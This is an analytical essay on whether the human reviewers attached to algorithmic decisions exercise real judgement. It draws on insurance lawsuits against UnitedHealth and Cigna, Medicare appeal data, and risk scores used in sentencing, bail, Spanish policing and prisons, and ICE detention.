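UnitedHealth's insurance agreements stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, who first sued in November 2023, allege that a program called nH Predict made those decisions. It compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much post-acute care she needs. They say that UnitedHealth applied this estimate regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and that employees who departed from it risked losing their jobs. If that is true, staff had neither the authority nor the incentive to change a result, so their review was nominal.

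A UnitedHealth spokesperson said in 2023 that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports. According to the court's opinion, the company also denied using nH Predict at all. The two statements are consistent only if the second meant that the company did not use the tool for coverage decisions. Even a guide can determine the outcome if staff nearly always follow it, as German banks did with low SCHUFA scores. The most useful evidence would be how often UnitedHealth's doctors approved more care than nH Predict had estimated.

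In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. A court can decide those two just by comparing what UnitedHealth wrote with what it did. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that software made the decisions.

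No plaintiff had finished the four-stage appeal, but Tunheim excused them from doing so because of two further allegations. The plaintiffs alleged that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, so the patient had to start again. They also alleged that UnitedHealth paid the few claims that got close to the final stage, which kept those claims out of court. If the first allegation is true, winning an appeal helped patients much less than it seemed to, since they might get only a short period of care before the next denial.

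The contract claims do not depend on what patients believed, so the plaintiffs should not have to show that anyone read the sentence about physicians or that it affected a patient's decision to appeal. All the plaintiffs appealed, at least to the first stage, so any trust they had in UnitedHealth's doctors did not make them accept the denial. A patient who trusted the supposed doctor and gave up at once would be much less likely to become a plaintiff.

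The plaintiffs offer another explanation for why patients don't appeal. They allege in their complaint, as quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal, that the insurer counts on patients' "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources to appeal". A patient can be too ill to appeal whether she thinks a doctor or a computer denied her claim.

Since the ruling, the two sides have mostly fought over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the magistrate judge refused to split the case that way, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage. An early answer would have been useful for this report, though it would have covered only a handful of patients. In March 2026 the magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, as reported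 in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs can now ask whether UnitedHealth designed the program to replace physicians' judgement, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026).

In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed over a year earlier. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the company blamed the delay on not having understood their theory of damages well enough. The magistrate judge allowed the new defence on 1 September, as the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records.

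It is hard to say what a patient loses when an insurer breaks a promise about who decides. She lost her care if a doctor would have approved it. Even if a doctor would have refused, she may have paid for a medical judgement she never received. She might also have chosen another insurer, or traditional Medicare, if UnitedHealth had told her that a program set the length of nursing stays. That last loss would come from a false belief, but it would have occurred when she bought the insurance, long before she had a denial to appeal.

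### A medical director who "pushes the button"

Cigna's suit is about bills for tests and treatment. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* say that their policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check some of these claims. Both sides describe it in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025):

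- *Cigna's account.* PxDx speeds up the approval of necessary services. It also picks out claims whose diagnosis codes or other details do not meet Cigna's coverage policy and sends them to a medical director. The director considers the procedure, the diagnosis, the policy and other basic information, and can then approve the denial.
- *The plaintiffs' account.* Doctors deny claims in batches and merely rubber-stamp what PxDx has selected, without evaluating each patient's claim.

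The sides therefore agree that a doctor signs off on the denials, but disagree about how much the doctor does first. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

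Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and the article was misleading and inflammatory. In its formal answer to the complaint (Cigna, 2025), the company also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". No court has tested the figure.

A very quick denial can still be correct. If a policy covers a test only for certain conditions and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may not need the patient's file to see that the claim fails. Cigna points out that ProPublica's own article described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims the company had a right to deny. But if a clinic enters the wrong code for a patient who does have one of the listed conditions, a doctor who compares only the codes would miss a mistake that they could have caught by reading the medical notes.

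Cigna argued that it had kept its promise even if the plaintiffs' account was true, because they alleged that doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the policy as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He read the policy as promising more than what Baum and Laux call a gate. He assumed for this ruling that the allegations were true, so whether Cigna's directors only pushed a button remains undecided.

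The plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty survived, as did those under California's unfair competition law, though not for every plaintiff. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because no plaintiff had identified policy terms that covered the treatment. The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. The surviving claims are about how Cigna made its coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs could win them without proving that Cigna owed anyone payment for a particular test.

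Three of the original six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, were apparently wrong in alleging that PxDx had denied their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials always came with a particular kind of letter and that these three had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, and Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. This does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the claims, but it suggests that patients can learn little about the reviewer from a refusal.

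Randall Rentsch may have lost more by misunderstanding how Cigna handled his claim. Cigna told him in a 2016 letter that PxDx had processed a claim, but he says he learned what that meant only in March 2023, from ProPublica. His plan gave him three years to sue for benefits, and that time had run out. The judge thought his ignorance was at best excusable neglect. His fiduciary claim survived because its shorter time limit starts only when a person actually knows of the breach.

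Of the people in these two lawsuits, Rentsch comes closest to having lost a remedy because he was wrong about who decided his claim. He might have sued in time if he had received a plain explanation in 2016. But an earlier suit might still have won him nothing, since the other plaintiffs' benefit claims failed under the policy terms. Cigna responds to the charge of secrecy by saying that its PxDx letters gave the specific reasons for the denial, the coverage policy and the way to appeal. Those details would probably be more useful to a patient with a wrong diagnosis code than the name "PxDx", which also wouldn't tell a patient whether a doctor had read her file.

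By August 2026, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh were the only named plaintiffs left, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The case shares witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut. The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients, and the court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

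### Few appeals and many reversals

Cigna also says that its medical directors can and would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary. It gives no overturn rate for PxDx. There are good figures for Medicare Advantage, however, in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, used data that insurers have to send to the government. They cover appeals to the insurer itself:

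| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of decisions |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

The numbers of appeals and reversals follow from KFF's percentages. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worried that an apparent human would make people overestimate the chance of an override. Medicare Advantage patients seem either to underestimate that chance or not to act on it, since they appeal about one denial in nine but usually win. South Africans refused the SRD grant appealed in huge numbers and almost always lost. An accurate idea of their chances cannot by itself explain why people appeal in these two systems.

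The 80.7% overturn rate covers only denials that were appealed. Patients and doctors choose which denials to contest, and they probably choose the stronger cases, so insurers might not reverse the same share of all denials if everybody appealed. On these figures alone, that share could be anywhere between about 9%, if every unappealed denial was sound, and about 98%, if every one would have been reversed. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that over 90% of UnitedHealth's claim denials are reversed on appeal and treat this as proof that nH Predict is inaccurate, but that figure also covers only appealed denials.

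If the remaining denials had also been appealed and only one in ten had been overturned, about 360,000 more patients' requests would have been approved, nearly as many as were actually approved on appeal.

Older figures for traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, also suggest that people do not simply appeal where they are most likely to win. In 2022 they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment they appealed only 1.5% of denials, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. People may have contested only their strongest equipment cases. Alternatively, ambulance denials may be appealed more often because ambulance companies, which carry the same patients repeatedly, have more money at stake and more practice at appealing.

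A reversal also does not prove that the first reviewer was careless. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case, even a careful doctor might have denied it. The data do not include the reasons for reversals. They also do not separate post-acute care from other services, so they cannot be used to test the plaintiffs' claims about nH Predict.

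One reason so few patients appeal could be that they are told a doctor reviews denials, and so assume the refusal is medically sound. This misplaced trust could do real harm, because it could keep patients from using a remedy that works.

But KFF's figures cannot separate this from other reasons. The *Lokken* plaintiffs mention illness and lack of knowledge, and a patient may also accept a cheaper treatment. The doctor's office often handles the appeal, so a clerk's belief about the chance of success may matter more than the patient's. Appeal rates also varied between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. Overturn rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. To judge her chances, a patient would need to know her own insurer's overturn rate, preferably for her kind of treatment. The government is collecting more detailed data in a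 pilot this year and expects to extend the requirement to all plans in 2027.

### Medicare's paid reviewers

On 1 January 2026 the federal government began using prior authorisation for more services in traditional Medicare. The programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to KFF, it is meant to test technologies such as AI for reviewing requests, and the services include skin substitutes for severe wounds, nerve stimulator implants and devices for incontinence.

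When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced the programme in 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. UnitedHealth and Cigna made the same kind of promise.

The value of the promise depends partly on who employs the clinicians. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, says the government pays WISeR's contractors from the savings their denials produce. In a hypothetical case where a contractor keeps a tenth of the savings, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn it $2,000, and approving the implant would earn it nothing. A clinician could have full authority to approve treatment and still work for a company that earns more when she refuses. CMS could limit this incentive by taking the money back after a successful appeal, but that would affect only the denials people contest, which in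 2022 were 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare.

That earlier record gives some basis for judging WISeR's results. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of requests in the 2024 financial year, and 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. A higher denial rate under WISeR would be hard to interpret, because the government chose services that it considers vulnerable to waste or fraud. It would be more worrying if appeals also succeeded much more often, although differences in which cases are appealed would again complicate the comparison.

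### Laws that require a doctor's own judgement

When Cigna's customers sued, California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off met this requirement. Again assuming that the allegations were true, Drozd disagreed and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

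Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, makes Cigna's argument harder to use because it also specifies what the doctor must do. According to Knight, a medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on another person's recommendation. Approving a batch would clearly break the first requirement. The others are harder to enforce, since a name and a time in a log cannot prove that the director used her own judgement when she agreed with the software.

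Drozd thought that requiring a clinician would probably lead insurers to pay more claims, but he based this on the plaintiffs' allegation that PxDx let Cigna deny claims it used to pay. The experiment with Greek teachers, who left much of a harsh marking error uncorrected, gives less reason to expect that result.

Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, object that human review helps one patient at a time, because a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged and the next person has to appeal too. They studied home care under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, including the kind of algorithm that cut Dobbs's hours in Arkansas. In 2018 Missouri published a draft of its new algorithm, and an outside audit projected that more than half of the people receiving care would lose it. After advocates pressed the state, the final version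 cut off far fewer people, though some long-time recipients still lost their care. Changing the algorithm before it took effect helped people who might never have appealed, which is a considerable advantage where most people don't appeal. Osman and colleagues still consider such fixes inadequate without a wider campaign for universal care.

Arizona's law may also do little for people in Medicare Advantage. Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrides state statutes on how these insurers must decide claims, and it would probably override a requirement of independent judgement too. California's law survived in the Cigna case because the plaintiffs had employee plans, which fall under a different federal statute with an exception for state insurance laws. Two patients in the same city could therefore be refused by the same software, but only one of them could rely on the state's requirement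 that a doctor review the claim. The Medicare Advantage patient would have to rely on her insurance contract and on federal rules, which require insurers to consider her medical history, her physicians' recommendations and her clinical notes.

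## Justice: officials who may depart from a risk score

A criminal defendant usually sees the judge, hears her reasons and can answer them, often through a lawyer, whereas patients seldom meet the doctor to whom an insurer attributes a denial. Judges, police officers and prison staff who work with risk scores also generally have the power to disregard them. If people are mistaken about these officials, they misjudge how often the officials disregard the scores or how much of their opinion comes from them.

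### A secret score and a visible judge

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to estimate the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation.

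Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), upheld the use of the score. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and it expected judges to use their discretion in each case. It also required every report with such a score to give the judge four warnings:

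- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

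A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong for the defendant in front of her or in which direction.

Loomis could contest some of what went into his score. He had the same copy of the report as the judge, with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct a wrong answer, such as an arrest counted twice, or argue that other facts made the score misleading. But he could not see how much each answer counted, so he had no way to show that the program gave arrests too much weight. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

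Loomis need not have been mistaken about who decided for any of this to happen. The judge told him in open court that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk, and Loomis challenged the score up to the state's highest court. The trial judge later said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That is weak evidence, since few judges would admit the opposite. But if it is true, the score did not harm Loomis, and if it is false, the harm came from the score and the judge's use of it.

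He may have misunderstood another point, that his plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed shooting charges. The Supreme Court acknowledged "miscommunications and uncertainty" about this at the plea hearing, although the judge eventually explained the rule. Such a misunderstanding can affect whether someone pleads guilty, but it has nothing to do with the risk score.

Green argues that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security and makes the use of flawed algorithms seem legitimate. *Loomis* fits that argument fairly well. The Supreme Court accepted a score that no defendant could fully examine, partly because a judge could disregard it. In support, the court quoted the state's Department of Corrections, which predicted that its staff would disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases. Sentencing judges may behave quite differently from corrections staff.

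Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court joined the opinion but added that a judge who considers a risk tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This would help defendants more than the four warnings do, because defendants would know which facts to contest.

### Bail judges who disagree with the score

American judges also see risk scores when they decide whether to hold someone before trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that human discretion often influences the final decision when people use predictive tools. They quote Albright (2019) as saying that there is "not necessarily a one-to-one mapping" from a tool to the outcome. This counts against any general claim that the judge is there only for show, since bail judges do look past the score and a defendant can ask them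 to.

Her chance of success is harder to measure. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases and no score in odd-numbered ones. Comparing the two sets of decisions should show how much the score changed them. Raji and Liu object that a judge who sees scores in only half of cases may ignore them all to stay consistent, and might rely on them much more if every case had one.

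Raji and Liu suggest two other reasons a judge might respond less to a score. She may have seen too many "high risk" results to act on them all, or she may have learned that the tool makes mistakes. In each of these models, whether the judge follows the score depends partly on the cases she heard earlier, so a defendant could make the same argument to the same judge in two different months and have different prospects. Raji and Liu base the models on psychology and explore them by simulation with the Dane County data, which shows what could happen but not how often it does.

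### Women whom Spanish police rate as low risk

A victim who asks for protection can also misjudge what an official will do with a score. When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, the police fill in a questionnaire about her situation, and a system called VioGén calculates her risk of further violence. The police use the result to decide how much protection she needs, and they can raise the risk level themselves. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports officials' estimate that the police accept the score about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) gives the same figure from an audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, but the audit had only limited data. Spain may have changed the system or its use since.

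Raji and Liu's model helps to interpret the 95%. Let *a* be the share of cases in which an officer would have chosen the computer's answer without seeing it, and *J* the chance that she gives way when her own answer differs. The rate of agreement is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *J*.

The 95% agreement rate alone doesn't establish that officers defer to VioGén. If they would have agreed with the software in 80% of cases anyway, they give way in three out of four disagreements, but if they would have agreed in 95%, they never give way. Critics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* think that some officers rely blindly on the result, and that few have training in gender-based violence.

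The word "low" may mislead a woman more than the officer's presence does. According to interior ministry figures reported in The Star, about 14% of women with a low rating, and 8% of those with a negligible one, later reported further harm. Most people would not call a one-in-seven chance low. Telling a woman that figure would give her a better reason to take precautions than telling her only that a computer had produced her rating.

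The same investigation found that at least 247 women had been killed by current or former partners since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. The ratings could still be informative. If 80% of all the women assessed had one of those two ratings, to take an invented figure, their risk of being killed would be about a third of that of women with higher ratings, though this wouldn't help a woman who went without protection because of her rating.

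Lobna Hemid was one such woman. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), quoting the New York Times, reports that the police in Madrid accepted a low rating for her in 2022 and she went home with no further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. An officer who raised the rating might have saved her, so its acceptance is the obvious thing to blame. The facts of her death do not establish that she trusted the rating because an officer had endorsed it, or that she would otherwise have pressed for protection or gone somewhere safer. We would need to know both to also blame a false belief about the chance of an override.

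Researchers could ask survivors such questions. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that Eticas interviewed women who had survived domestic abuse as part of its audit. It also reports that Eticas conducted the audit externally after the interior ministry did not approve a confidential internal one in 2018.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes another mother, whom it calls Itziar P. The police had rated her case as low risk, but she still asked a judge to forbid her children's father, Ricardo C., from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because of the police's estimate. Seven months later, in September 2018, Ricardo C. killed their two daughters while they were staying with him.

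In this case, the rating affected the judge's actions rather than the mother's. A fuller explanation of VioGén would have helped her little, since she already doubted the result and had asked the right person for help. It might have helped the judge, who could easily have mistaken a police report for an officer's independent assessment. The judge might still have made the same decision, because the rating was only one of the reasons for it.

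### Prison staff in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that justice professionals make the final decision and need not agree with the algorithm, but seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases. Because this is an impression rather than a measured override rate, a prisoner cannot tell from it how likely officials are to depart from a score that is against her.

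She might not want officials to depart from the score more often, either. Carlos Castillo, a researcher who has studied the system, considers it about as accurate as human experts and says it tends to be more lenient, according to ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*. If so, a prisoner who hopes a person will overrule the computer may be judged more harshly by that person. He also describes the tool as the centrepiece of the process that leads to a petition for parole, so the score can matter well before the final decision.

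Staff can also lack a valid score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not done one or let it expire after six months. The figure may not hold for prisoners in general or for those seeking parole. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

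Other Spanish prisons use an older ten-factor formula, which the justice ministry commissioned from a psychologist in 1993. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found it cited in more than 200 court rulings from 2024. The formula rates foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors. A prisoner who takes a dispute over temporary release to court may expect a fresh opinion but find the judge citing the same formula. A citation does not prove that the judge followed the formula, since a judge who rejected it would also have to mention it.

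*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of RisCanvi and VioGén, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It draws on laws, technical assessments and official documents, which are suitable evidence about officials but not about what prisoners or victims expect of them.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

Under US immigration law, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, an officer can often release her, with or without a bond, if she persuades the officer that she is not dangerous and will attend her hearings. In 2013, ICE began using a risk tool to assist these officers. It could recommend release, bond or detention, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

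Two detainees, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, brought a class action against ICE's New York office in 2020. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a case also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*, sets out their evidence. ICE had apparently changed the tool so that it stopped recommending bond in about 2015 and release in about 2017. The table combines figures from that opinion with later ones from Newsday:

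| Period | Cases ending in release | Cases in which ICE set a bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to early June 2017 | about 16% | about 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The fall was just as steep among people the tool rated a low risk both of fleeing and of causing danger. ICE released, or offered bond to, 47% of them before June 2017 and 4% afterwards.

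ICE denied having a policy of releasing nobody. Its lawyers said a supervisor made the final decision in every case after using the tool, which left the decision "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". They pointed out that most of the people it arrested had convictions or pending charges, and that officers had begun to depart from the tool's recommendations more often. Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that more departures did not explain why releases had collapsed. An officer can also depart from a recommendation by detaining someone.

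Hellerstein concluded that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed. In March 2020 he ordered the office to return to the standards it had used before June 2017. He had figures on how officers had used their discretion, whereas the Wisconsin court had relied on its expectations of how judges would use theirs.

On the day of each man's arrest, ICE notified him in writing that it would not set a bond and that he could ask an immigration judge to review that decision. The notice was accurate about the remedy, even if no officer had considered releasing him. Velesaca had a bond hearing 34 days after his arrest, and the judge refused bond because of his drink-driving record. Uzategui also had a hearing. Neither man gave up review out of trust in the officer, and the plaintiffs did not need to show that anyone else had.

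The plaintiffs alleged that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people whose cases they heard, but only after weeks or months in jail. They attributed the delay to the wait for a first hearing and the difficulty of finding a lawyer in time to prepare. If an officer had told a detainee on the first day that the office released almost nobody, she might have asked for a hearing a little sooner, but she would still have been detained that night and probably for the next few weeks. By the truthful-description test, most of the harm came from the policy and the delay in getting bond.

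Secrecy may have done more damage by delaying a challenge to the policy. ICE did not argue that a no-release policy would be lawful. If it had announced one in 2017, lawyers could have sued at once. Instead, the New York Civil Liberties Union had to uncover the pattern through a freedom-of-information request in 2018, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* by The Bronx Defenders, which represents the plaintiffs. For nearly three years, the office detained thousands of people while it appeared to consider each case. Some of them might have gone home earlier if ICE had disclosed the policy.

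Later events make that less certain. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs' lawyers complained in December 2020 that ICE was still using the altered tool despite the judge's order. Under a settlement in 2022, officers had to document their assessment of each person, undergo training and hand out a form explaining people's rights. These are sensible ways to get officers to review cases properly, and they would also make the review look more real to a detainee. Yet the share of people who got release or bond stayed below 2%. In August 2025, Hellerstein found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" and ordered it to comply. According to City Limits, another lawyer at The Bronx Defenders called the initial decisions a "rubber stamp".

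The remedy in Velesaca's notice has since become less dependable. In mid-2025 the Trump administration declared that anyone who had entered the country without inspection must stay in detention without bond, according to NYCLU's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration's New Mandatory Detention Policy*. The appeals court that covers New York rejected that policy in April 2026, but courts for two other regions had accepted it, as International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Immigration Detention Lawsuit Ends in Major Court Defeat* (2026) reports. After those rulings, a detainee who knew that the ICE officer would not release her still had to find out whether an immigration judge in her region could.
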